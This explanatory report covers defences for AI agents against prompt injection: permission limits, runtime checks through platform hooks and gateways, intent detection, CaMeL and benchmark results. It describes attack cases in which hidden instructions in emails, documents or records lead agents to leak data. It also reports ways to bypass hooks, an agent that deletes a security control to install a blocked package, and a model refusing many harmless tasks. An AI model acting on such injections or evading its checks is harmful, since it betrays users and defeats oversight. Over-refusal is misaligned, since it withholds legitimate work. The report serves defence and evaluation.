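*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the best-known explanation. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent can follow them to collect the private data and send it out. The support agent has all three capabilities, so a hidden line in an email could make it leak customers' addresses, as with the refund agent.

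Meta built on this in October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because his own trifecta covered only the theft of data. If the retailer had stopped the support agent from sending messages but left its write access, a hidden instruction could still have cancelled the orders, though not stolen the addresses.

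Once the write access is gone, the retailer can break the combination in three places:

| What the retailer removes | What this prevents | What the retailer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email from outsiders | Hidden instructions arriving by email | The agent can no longer answer customers |
| Access to the order database | Theft of customers' order records | The agent can give only general answers |
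| Sending without approval | Stolen data leaving in a reply, if the employee notices it | Immediate replies, because an employee has to check each draft |

The retailer should remove the agent's permission to send emails, because the agent can do most of its work without it. Letting it email only existing customers would not be enough, because the attacker may be one. Alternatively, the retailer could keep the immediate replies and have the database release only the orders of the customer who is asking. But that requires a reliable way to identify the customer, and people can forge the sender's address on an email.

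Meta's original diagram of the Rule of Two marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change things as "safe". Critics pointed out that this combination can do harm even without private data, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Its researchers said they meant the rule as a minimum.

Another complaint was that many useful agents need all three properties, and that a person who has to approve hundreds of drafts will start approving them unread. Meta had acknowledged that some popular uses would be hard to fit into the rule and that a user might blindly confirm a warning. The rule remains useful for finding the agents that need attention, but an agent that passes isn't necessarily safe.

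### Giving each agent its own identity

The retailer's database also logs the agent's actions under the administrator's name, so nobody can tell later which of them looked up an order. To block the agent, the retailer would have to block her as well.

Such borrowing is common. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. In the same survey, 74% said agents often received more access than they needed. The survey had 228 respondents, and Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it.

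The shortcuts have a practical reason. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that an agent can't answer a login prompt that asks for a code from a phone, so it usually relies on a key or password that developers rarely change and often store in plain text. Another agent with access to the same files may find that key or password.

Microsoft now offers separate identities for agents. According to Compass Security, a security testing firm, a template called the "blueprint" holds the login credentials, while each agent identity created from it has its own permissions. An administrator can limit or remove one agent without affecting the others, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent based on it. Microsoft also warns that its system allows every request by an agent for an access token, a temporary digital pass, unless the customer has set a policy to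 block it.

Other products issue access for a single task and then withdraw it. Ynetnews' *Oasis Security raises $120M Series B* reports that Oasis's software evaluates what an agent is trying to do, grants only the access the task requires and leaves no standing permissions. Microsoft recommends a less strict version in which the agent keeps one identity and a few basic permissions, and any others expire.

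Expiry reduces the number of unused permissions, but it can't make an approved permission safe. In *What Least Privilege Really Means for AI Agents*, published by Zenity, Wise describes how an agent at PocketOS used valid standing access and lost an entire production database in nine seconds. Access that expired after five minutes would still have allowed this. To prevent it, the system would have had to refuse the agent access for that task.

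An identity is also useful only where other software checks it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live servers on the internet and found that 40.55% exposed their tools without any login, though some of these may offer only public information. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth logins and found at least one flaw in every one. South and colleagues note that browser agents avoid many of these checks because they operate websites through the screen, as a person would.

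### Testing whether a weakness is real

A large company may have thousands of excess permissions and too few people to fix them. Zenity's answer is "exposure management", which it says distinguishes weaknesses an attacker could use from those that are only theoretical.

Zenity's *Predicting Agent Risk Isn’t the Same As Proving It* explains that the software combines information about an agent's identity, data and behaviour into attack paths, and checks whether an attacker could follow each one from start to finish. For the support agent, the path runs from an outside email through the order database to an outgoing message. If the mailbox accepted only internal email, the path would have no starting point and the software should drop it. A path can also cross several agents, for example when one copies a stranger's text into a shared record and another treats that record as trustworthy.

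Zenity scores each remaining path from 0 to 100, and the same input always produces the same score. It also proposes a fix for a particular step, which the customer can apply as a rule that blocks or changes what the agent does while running.

This ranking is more useful than a plain list of settings, but Zenity's word "proven" may be too strong. The company describes the paths as "reachable end-to-end" and does not mention sending the agent a trial attack. Even when a path is open, an attack can fail if the model ignores the hidden instruction. Zenity gives no figures for how often its software reports a path that doesn't work or misses one that does.

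It does quote results from unnamed customers, such as an 80% reduction in risk at a large financial company, without explaining how the risk was measured. The same figures appear on Zenity's pages for its other products, so they are not evidence for exposure management in particular.

### Permitted actions for the wrong reason

Suppose the retailer has done all this. The support agent has its own read-only login, and its owner lets it send delivery details without approval when a customer's representative asks for them. Someone emails, claiming to be a customer's assistant and saying that the customer has agreed to share the delivery address. The agent should help if that is true but not if the sender is a stalker, and it would use the same permissions either way.

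Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed rule can solve this. A rule that ignores every claim of approval turns away people who have it, while accepting such claims lets in anyone willing to lie. When the agent must decide, it often has no evidence to tell honest claims from false ones. Their argument is informal, and narrow access still helps, because a liar who gets one address does less damage than one who gets fifty.

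## Intercepting an action before it takes effect

Checks made in advance can't stop the stalker who poses as a customer's assistant, so the remaining chance is to examine the support agent's request when the agent makes it. Runtime enforcement means allowing, changing or blocking an agent's action while the agent is working.

In an example Microsoft gives developers of security products, an employee tells an agent to email a customer, John Doe. The agent looks up his address and prepares the message, but also adds a hacker's address to the BCC field. Microsoft doesn't explain why, though an instruction hidden in Doe's customer record could have caused it.

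Outside software could stop this email in the platform that runs the agent, at a gateway in front of the email system, on the employee's machine, or on the network. Most agents pass through only some of these points. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author works at Zenity, applies an old computer security standard to such checkpoints: every action must pass through the checkpoint, the agent must not be able to tamper with it, and its rules must be simple enough to verify.

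### Inside the agent's platform

Copilot Studio has an interface for outside security products. Each time an agent is about to use a tool, the platform sends the product a description of the planned step and waits for a response. The description includes the user's message, the recent conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and the exact values the agent would pass to the tool. It can also include the agent's explanation of why it chose that tool.

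The checker therefore receives the employee's request, which mentions one customer, and an email with two recipients. In Microsoft's example, it replies with a block and gives the blind copy as the reason. The agent then stops and tells the user that it has blocked their message, according to Microsoft's instructions for administrators.

Zenity connects to Copilot Studio through this interface. Microsoft's own security product, Defender, uses it too, and Microsoft (2026) says Defender evaluates both the intent and the destination of each action.

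The checker can only allow or block the whole step. It can't delete the blind copy and let the rest of the email go, although Zenity's funding announcement lists modifying actions among its platform's capabilities. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* explains that rules that would normally edit a request only report the problem and let the request through. If an administrator had set a rule to remove suspicious addresses, the email would still reach the hacker, and the problem would only be logged.

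CrowdStrike's product also ignores the conversation that Microsoft sends and analyses only the tool's name and input values. It could detect a forbidden address, but it couldn't compare the recipients with the employee's request. Two products on the same interface can therefore differ greatly in what they can detect.

The interface has its own gaps. Microsoft skips the check for older "classic" agents, which mostly follow conversation paths written by a person. For other agents, the check happens before a tool runs, so the checker receives a poisoned document, along with the agent's next planned step, only after the agent has read it. The checker can still stop the email, but it can't keep the hidden instruction from reaching the model. It also can't block an answer that the agent types straight into the chat, because that involves no tool call.

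Customers also have to send a supplier their employees' conversations and the data their agents retrieve. Microsoft warns that the supplier may process this material in another region.

### A gateway in front of the tools

A gateway relays requests from agents to tools and can block them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers one in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. In March, AWS announced a feature that checks each request against the customer's rules before it reaches a tool (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The rules are separate from the agent's code, so a security team can change them without rewriting the agent.

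Customers write the rules in Cedar, a language AWS created for access rules. A rule can refer to the user's identity and to the values in the request. The gateway blocks any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides all rules that permit it. If a company permitted emails only when the blind copy field was empty, the gateway would block an email that blind-copied the hacker, however the hacker had worded the instruction. But the rule couldn't check whether John Doe was the customer the employee meant.

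Some employees may have good reasons to send blind copies, for example to a manager. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how a company can test a new rule before enforcing it. The gateway applies the rule to real requests without acting on the results, and counts how many decisions the rule would have changed.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises to intercept all agent traffic that passes through the gateway. But an agent whose code contains the mail system's password can connect to that system without going through the gateway. To prevent this, the company using the agent has to make the mail system accept agents' requests only from the gateway.

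### On the employee's machine

Coding agents read files and run commands on a developer's computer, and many of these actions never cross a network. The agents originally relied on the developer to approve risky steps. Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic's finding that users approved 93% of approval prompts, which makes approval a weak safeguard.

The hooks that Zenity uses to find coding agents can also block the agents' actions. Before Claude Code runs a command, it can send the command and details of the session to a script or an outside service, which can reject the command. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, notes that this needs no proxy or security certificate, and that the hook often also receives the location of the full transcript.

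Hooks can also change an action. In an example from Cursor's *Hooks*, a hook replaces a package installation command with a stricter version. If a coding agent were sending the email to John Doe, a hook could remove the hacker's address and let the email go through.

An installed hook doesn't necessarily block anything. Cisco's connector for Cursor only observes until the customer changes a setting. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment where hooks don't run. Anthropic lets administrators install hooks that users can't switch off. But it calls the filter that determines which commands trigger a hook "best-effort" and recommends Claude Code's separate permission system for hard limits.

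Attackers can also use hooks against the people who rely on them. Resilient Cyber describes a flaw that let a malicious code repository include its own hook and run commands on the machine of anyone who opened the repository. Another flaw let a very long command bypass the developer's list of forbidden commands. An agent can also split a forbidden action into several steps that the rules permit.

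Zenity relies on these hooks instead of its own monitoring program, so it can block only what each maker's hooks allow. The company also runs its own gateway for MCP servers, which gives it a second place to stop a coding agent's tool calls.

### On the network

The last opportunity to stop the request comes on the network between the agent and the email system. F5's products handle requests before they reach applications, interfaces and AI models. If the company routes the email request through an F5 device that can decrypt it, the device can stop the request whichever platform the agent runs on.

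The device receives the message's recipients and text, but not the employee's original instruction unless that conversation also passes through F5. Local file access and traffic that stays inside another company's cloud never reach it.

A security tool may be able to observe traffic without being able to stop it. F5 (2026) announced in June that it had bought SurePath AI, whose software finds agents partly by "out-of-band" analysis, or examining a copy of the traffic. This analysis can trigger an alarm, but it can't block the original request.

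Inline enforcement, by contrast, is runtime enforcement by a device or program that the agent's traffic must pass through. Zenity also calls its Copilot Studio connection "in-line", but there Microsoft keeps control of the email and only consults Zenity, which matters when Zenity doesn't respond.

### When no answer comes

Microsoft gives the checker less than a second to respond. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent publication, reports that Defender has the same limit and that the agent proceeds if Defender doesn't respond in time. Coding agents allow more time but also tend to continue when a check fails.

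| Platform | Time allowed | If no answer comes | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | 1 second | The action goes ahead | Administrators can choose "Block the query" |
| Claude Code | 10 minutes by default for a script or outside service | The ordinary permission check decides | A hook can block when it fails |
| Cursor | The platform's default, unless the customer sets a limit | The action goes ahead | A hook can block when it fails |

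Microsoft's instructions, which it labels a preview, are inconsistent about the stricter setting. They list it as an option for administrators, but also state without qualification that the agent proceeds if no decision arrives within a second. A customer can find out which is correct by disconnecting the checker in a test environment and seeing whether the agent proceeds.

Copilot Studio's one-second limit is tight. cdot65's *Design Decisions*, the notes to an open-source connector for coding agents, puts a single call to the connector's scanning service at about 600 milliseconds. A check of that length would leave Copilot Studio's supplier 400 milliseconds for everything else. Even when a language model does the judging, Claude Code allows 30 seconds by default, according to Anthropic. The one-second limit also gives attackers an opening, because overloading the checker would in effect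 switch it off.

Security engineers call this behaviour "failing open". The cdot65 notes defend it, arguing that a broken scanner should never stop a developer from working, and describe scanning as "a guardrail, not a gate". In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that Cursor ran a command after the hook returned a badly formatted refusal. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, called failing open "the wrong default" for security.

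A Claude Code hook can also fail for reasons other than a slow answer. If an administrator mistypes the hook's location, it never runs and, by default, the agent carries on without it. A hook script that ends with the usual error code, 1, doesn't normally block the action either, because the code for blocking is 2.

The better default while the checker is down depends on the action. A company can reasonably let an agent read a stock report, but it should block payments and outgoing customer data, since an hour's delay usually does less harm than a transfer it can't reverse.

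### Allow, modify, block or shut down

Besides allowing, modifying or blocking an action, Zenity can shut down the whole agent after a severe breach, Deutscher reports.

Modifying the email would serve the employee best, because the message would reach John Doe but not the hacker. But the employee may never learn that someone attacked the agent, and the hidden instruction would remain in the customer record for the next person who asks about John Doe.

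Blocking is simpler, but its effect depends on what the agent does next. In Copilot Studio, the agent stops. Claude Code shows the model the reason for the refusal and lets it continue, so the model can correct a mistake but can also look for another way to take the blocked action. Zenity's page on coding agents describes an agent that is stopped from installing a malicious package, deletes the security control and installs the package anyway. A product that judged each step separately could miss the connection between the refusal and the deletion.

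Shutting the agent down ends such attempts, but it also cuts off everyone else who uses the agent. If one agent answers all of a retailer's customers, an attacker could take the service offline by sending an email that triggers a shutdown. Through Microsoft's interface, Zenity can only allow or block a single step, so it would need another form of access to shut down an agent there.

Deutscher reports that after a breach, the platform records each step of the agent's reasoning that led to it and identifies the application and user session that launched the agent. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft supplies the identifiers for this, including one for the conversation and optional ones for the plan and the step. An investigator could trace the hacker's address from the email back to the customer record.

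The user's identity is also optional. An agent that starts automatically when an email arrives may have no employee directing it, in which case the log can contain only the trigger, not a person's name. Even when there is a user, as in Microsoft's example, the session belongs to an employee who did nothing wrong. The log shows where the breach happened, but someone still has to find out who planted the instruction.

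### From a plain sentence to a guardrail

In Zenity's platform, administrators can describe in ordinary language what agents must not do. According to Deutscher, an AI assistant turns the description into guardrails, and the platform updates them when users add a new application. Zenity has not explained the conversion in detail, but AWS has described a similar feature of its own.

AWS's software drafts one or more Cedar rules from the sentence and checks that they fit the available tools. It then uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical checking, to look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The customer can correct these before enforcing any rules.

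A rule can still easily differ in a small way from the sentence it is supposed to express. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John may process refunds, and only of "$500 or less". The Cedar rule beneath it requires the amount to be less than 500, so John could refund $499.99 but not $500. AWS doesn't attribute this rule to its automatic converter, and a person may have written it. The automatic checks might not catch the error, because a limit just below $500 is reasonable in itself.

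Other policy sentences have no exact equivalent as a rule. An administrator might write that agents must not email customer data to outsiders. But customers are outsiders too, and an email about a customer's order contains customer data. The administrator probably means that each customer may receive only their own data, but a rule that allows email only to company addresses would block every reply to a customer. A rule that exempted customers would let an attacker with a customer account receive everyone's records.

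Automatic updates add another risk, since a guardrail that worked for the old email system may have a different effect in a new one. Log-only testing helps, but a customer can misread the results. AWS suggests that a rule which changes no decisions over a long period is safe to enforce, in the sense that it won't block current traffic. But a rule that never matches because of a mistake would also change no decisions, so the customer should also send a forbidden request and confirm that the rule stops it.

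### What "deterministically" means

In its funding announcement, Zenity wrote that its platform "deterministically allows, modifies or blocks an action before it occurs". It said the platform does this by understanding an agent's intent, but the two claims are hard to combine.

A deterministic rule, such as "refuse any email with a blind copy", gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. "Refuse any email that doesn't fit what the employee wanted" requires judgement, and a language model making that judgement may allow an email one day and block an identical one the next. Rewording the request slightly or updating the model could also change the answer.

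Resilient Cyber makes the same distinction, which its author considers fundamental but his employer's announcement blurs. He argues that a classifier that decides whether an action looks safe is "non-deterministic by nature" and doesn't meet the old requirement that people be able to verify a checkpoint's rules. He prefers explicit rules and cites research in which a monitor based on them raised agents' compliance with written policies from 48% to 93%.

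Zenity separates two functions on its page about coding agents, though its funding announcement merges them. "Enforce" covers what it calls deterministic policy, such as which agents a company permits and which tools they may reach. "Protect" covers analysis of intent, based on the agent's prompts, commands, memory and data.

A more generous reading is that a model judges the action and a fixed rule then acts on the result. AWS offers something similar. In one of its examples, a filter scores how likely a message is to contain violent content, and the gateway refuses any message that scores above 0.7. The gateway applies this rule the same way every time, but the score is an estimate. AWS warns that a low threshold blocks legitimate requests and a high one may let threats through.

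On this reading, "deterministically" means that an agent can't override a refusal once the platform has decided on one. This is valuable because a hijacked agent may ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. But enforcing the decision doesn't make it consistent, and a consistent decision can still be wrong, as with John's $500 refund, which would fail every time.

### F5's case for combining the two products

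F5 justifies the purchase by arguing that each company has half of what customers need. Otto quotes Anand, F5's product chief, as saying that "Zenity alone can enforce to the extent of its integrations." F5 can enforce in the traffic itself, but Anand concedes that it does so without knowing the agent's task. The companies plan to train Zenity's models of agent behaviour on F5's traffic data, and to use Zenity's profiles of each agent's normal behaviour in F5's controls.

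Through its interface, Microsoft decides which agents Zenity can check, how long a check may take and whether Zenity can edit an action. Zenity's integration with Claude is limited in another way, because Claude's compliance interface supplies records of activity and Zenity adds its controls separately.

François Locoh-Donou, F5's chief executive, went further, saying that "context alone can only raise an alert", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *F5 Zenity Acquisition*. This understates what Zenity can already do, which includes blocking actions through Copilot Studio and the hooks of coding agents. F5 may also have exaggerated its own shortcomings. In June it advertised that its platform classified agents' activity by intent, so that security teams would know "not just what is running but why". Intent inferred from traffic is probably less reliable than intent taken from the agent's instructions,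 but F5 did not present it as less reliable when selling the product.

Anand gives the example of a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction that leads an agent to expose files and passwords. He claims that with the combined product, the agent could still read the invitation and do its job while F5 blocked the instruction.

This could work for a scheduling agent that a company runs in its own data centre. Suppose the agent's requests to the calendar, the file store and the language model all pass through F5. Zenity's profile would show that the agent only books meetings, so F5 could refuse its request for a file of passwords without relying on any agent platform. Blocking that request is more dependable than trying to recognise the hidden instruction in the invitation, as Anand proposes.

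The benefit shrinks if the company builds the same agent in Copilot Studio and connects it to Microsoft's calendar and file storage. Most of that traffic stays in Microsoft's cloud, where F5 doesn't carry it. Zenity would still have to use Microsoft's interface, with its one-second limit and its choice between allowing and blocking.

Zenity's own demonstration attack on the Comet browser would be harder still to intercept. It took place in the user's browser, so none of it would have passed through an F5 device in front of the company's applications. If the company also sent all its employees' web traffic through F5, the device might have kept the stolen password from leaving by blocking traffic to an unfamiliar destination. Zenity mentions the Comet attack in its funding announcement but doesn't name Comet among the products its platform covers.

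The combination therefore helps most with agents that a company builds and hosts itself. A customer whose agents run mainly in Microsoft's or Salesforce's cloud, or on developers' laptops, would gain much less from F5's position on the network.

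## Judging whether an action fits the agent's purpose

F5 can stop an agent's request on the network, but it first has to determine which requests are wrong. Zenity says it can identify them by comparing each action with the agent's intended purpose. Software can't observe a purpose, so it has to infer one from what people have written and what the agent has done.

### Four ways to infer a purpose

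| Evidence | What the software reads | What it produces | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | A statement of what the agent is for, and the agent's actions | A match or a mismatch | The statement is too vague or out of date |
| User's request | The request and the steps the agent takes to fulfil it | An estimate of how far the two diverge | It flags steps that are unexpected but necessary |
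| Past behaviour | Earlier tool calls and data access | A score for how unusual an action is | It flags new kinds of legitimate work and misses harm that looks routine |
| A second model's judgement | Any of the above, plus the proposed action | A verdict, often with a reason | It gives inconsistent answers, and an attacker's text may mislead it too |

The refund agent's written purpose might be "process refund requests", an example of an approved goal that Zenity's *Beyond Authorization* gives. The software could catch the attack hidden in the PDF, because emailing fifty customers' addresses to a stranger clearly doesn't fit that purpose. But it would allow a fraudulent refund for a kettle that arrived intact, since paying refunds is within the purpose. A more detailed statement would exclude more actions, but someone has to keep it up to date. If the shop starts sending out replacement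 kettles and nobody updates the statement, every replacement will look like a hijacking.

The user's request is more specific than the agent's overall purpose. Zenity calls what the user asks for "input intent" and what the agent's steps add up to "execution intent". It looks for "intent drift" between them, for example when an agent asked to summarise quarterly revenue opens payroll records. Unexpected steps are often legitimate, and Zenity admits that it is hard to decide how much divergence matters. The method also assumes that the request is honest, so it would find no drift when a shop's agent grants a fraudster the refund they asked for.

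Comparing an agent's actions with its past behaviour requires no description of its purpose. If the refund agent has opened one order per case thousands of times, a case in which it opens fifty will stand out. But a legitimate task can also stand out, such as a product recall in which the shop asks the agent to write to everyone who bought a faulty kettle. A new agent has no history to compare against, and if an agent has leaked data since its first day, leaking looks normal. Zenity considers this comparison the most promising technique for monitoring agents at work, but writes that using it across a whole company "without drowning analysts in false positives is the ongoing challenge".

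A second model can combine all this evidence. It could learn from the shop's instructions that a recall is under way and allow the fifty emails. But it may have to read the same PDF that misled the agent.

Many products also use small classifiers, which are faster because they only judge whether a text is an attempt to manipulate an agent. Developers train them on attacks and on harmless text that resembles attacks. Zenity also describes passing text through a small language model and reading the model's internal activity, which can reveal a manipulation attempt that wouldn't show up in the model's answer. Such a classifier could detect the hidden line in the PDF, but not an agent's own mistake, such as paying every customer twice.

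### What Zenity documents

Zenity's *AI Detection & Response*, the documentation for its monitoring product, lists "Intent Breaking", or behaviour that departs from the user's request, among the threats that the product uses language models to detect. According to the documentation, these checks run asynchronously, so the agent keeps running while a check is in progress, and their results are "probabilistic".

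An alert may therefore arrive after the email has gone, despite the deterministic blocking that Zenity promised in August.

Zenity does offer to block some actions in advance. For agents that companies build themselves, its documentation describes a separate engine that examines each prompt, tool call and retrieved document and returns "Allow" or "Deny". Zenity's product page, *See the Threat, Stop the Action*, also says that "inline detections" can block a risky action the moment it happens. Neither page says that these blocks depend on a comparison with the user's request. The documentation may be out of date, because it omits the coding agents that Zenity now covers.

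Zenity's account of the four methods leaves gaps:

- **Written purpose:** Zenity advises customers to write one sentence for each agent, but doesn't explain what its software does when that sentence is vague or missing.
- **User's request:** It doesn't say how far an agent may depart from the request before the software raises an alert.
- **Past behaviour:** The documentation mentions unusual patterns, but not how much history the software needs or how quickly it adapts to new work.
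- **Second model:** Zenity doesn't name the models or publish their error rates.

*Beyond Authorization* advises buyers to ask any supplier where its training labels come from, how it handles false positives when blocking, and how it classifies attacks. Zenity answers these questions only in part. It says it based its attack categories on real attacks and uses different models for alerting and blocking, but it gives no figures for how well either works.

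### Limiting what a stranger's text can do

A detector leaves the agent unchanged and is meant to recognise when something has gone wrong. The alternative is to build the agent so that text from untrusted sources can't determine its actions. Willison (2025) discusses several such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They sacrifice some of the agent's flexibility to make it more secure.

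The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains, CaMeL changes how an agent is built, not how it is watched. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

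1. A planning model receives the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the last email, find Bob's address in it, and send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A "quarantined" model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns an address.
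4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. It also keeps track of anything derived from the address.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a fixed rule checks the tags. If the user already trusts the address, the interpreter sends the email. If not, it can ask the user to approve it.

A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email. But it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design, which separated the two models but had no tags, was open to that attack. CaMeL's final check is meant to stop it.

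The rules are short programs. Each one receives a proposed tool call with its tagged values and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Because each rule checks only one call at a time, it can't easily express a requirement about the whole task, such as that an agent must close every incident ticket it opens. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the complete plan before the agent uses any tool.

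CaMeL treats the user's request as the purpose, so it doesn't have to infer anyone's intent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that the request may itself be malicious. This matters for the refund agent, whose requests come from strangers. The shop would have to write the plan from its own instructions and treat the customer's message as untrusted. Even then, CaMeL couldn't verify whether the kettle was cracked.

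It also adds work. Tallam and Miller estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Companies also have to write and maintain rules for each tool. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged this burden and the risk that users will approve requests without reading them.

### What the restrictions cost

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel booking, with 97 harmless tasks and 35 goals that an attacker pursues through prompt injection. Testers count both the tasks the agent completes and the attacks that succeed, because an agent could block every attack by refusing every task.

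Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. A rival's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best, but the gap between the two rates suggests that CaMeL's completion rate depends heavily on the setup.

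In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together, with 949 attack cases per model. CaMeL cut the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, it also reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

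The strongest models gained much less protection from CaMeL than the average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A company using either of the strongest models would have given up more than one task in eight to stop attacks that rarely or never worked in this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may be due to the attacks chosen for the benchmark, and that stronger ones might succeed.

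A model's familiarity with a benchmark can also distort the results. The same paper reports that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the setting with attacks. That refusal count is hard to reconcile with the 69% completion rate the paper gives for Fable 5 on the same tasks without CaMeL.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all relied on one agent passing a stranger's text to another as if it were an instruction. A modified version that kept instructions and data separate between agents stopped all of these attacks, but lowered scores on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

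The drawback is greater for agents that operate a screen, because they normally look at it before deciding each step. A CaMeL-style planner has to prepare for every screen the agent might encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that its plans for such agents contained an average of 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The best commercial models kept at most 57% of their performance with this approach.

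Intervening while the agent works can disrupt harmless tasks less. *Kairos* (2026) tested a system that can hold back an action's effects during a task. On open-ended tasks, the system reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from 53.3% to 51.7%. But when attacks were present, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with the defence and 55.5% without it, because later steps often depended on something the system had held back.

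On another benchmark, attackers optimised their instructions against Kairos, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed much more often than fixed tests suggest.

### How well current models resist on their own

Developers report how often their models obey hidden instructions in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures:

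| Claude model | Test | Successful attacks, one attempt | Successful attacks, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

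The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. The last column matters more for an agent that reads email, since an attacker can send another message with almost no effort.

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, Anthropic developed the newer benchmark with Gray Swan, a security company, and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and replaced the older one because Claude models had come close to a perfect score. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark.

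The Decoder also reports that none of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real websites, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, which it presented in August, shows that real products can still fail, although it may have involved a different model.

In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5, which allowed the attacker 100 attempts per environment, improved safeguards around the model reduced successful attacks from 8.0% to 1.4%. Safeguards helped Opus 4.6 less when it operated a screen, and 57.1% of attacks still succeeded after 200 attempts. The benefit of a product like Zenity's could vary just as much.

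Other developers publish less. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks against its connections to other software, while Google published no injection results for Gemini. Buyers therefore can't use these documents to rank the three companies.

Some researchers also question how developers present their results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic reported weaker blocking of prompt injections under a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5 show comparable declines. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large red-teaming study, in which people deliberately attacked models to find weaknesses and had some success against every leading model.

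### How many alerts are real

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, because malicious actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It would correctly flag 90 actions and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

The detector catches 90 malicious actions and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 legitimate actions, or about 1,000. Of roughly 1,090 alerts, only 90 are real. A false positive rate of 0.01% changes the result considerably:

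| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actions caught | 90 | 90 |
| Legitimate actions flagged | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Total alerts | About 1,090 | About 190 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 47% |

These numbers are illustrative because Zenity hasn't published either rate. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 180 hours at the higher rate and about 32 at the lower one. Alerts don't interrupt legitimate work, but someone may read them only after the harm is done.

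Blocking prevents the 90 malicious actions but also stops the legitimate ones. At the higher rate, the company blocks about 11 legitimate actions for each malicious one, so blocking is worthwhile only if a malicious action does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrongful block. At the lower rate, it is worthwhile if a malicious action does about as much harm as a wrongful block. For the refund agent, this favours blocking unusual transfers of customer data but only raising an alert about an unusual order lookup.

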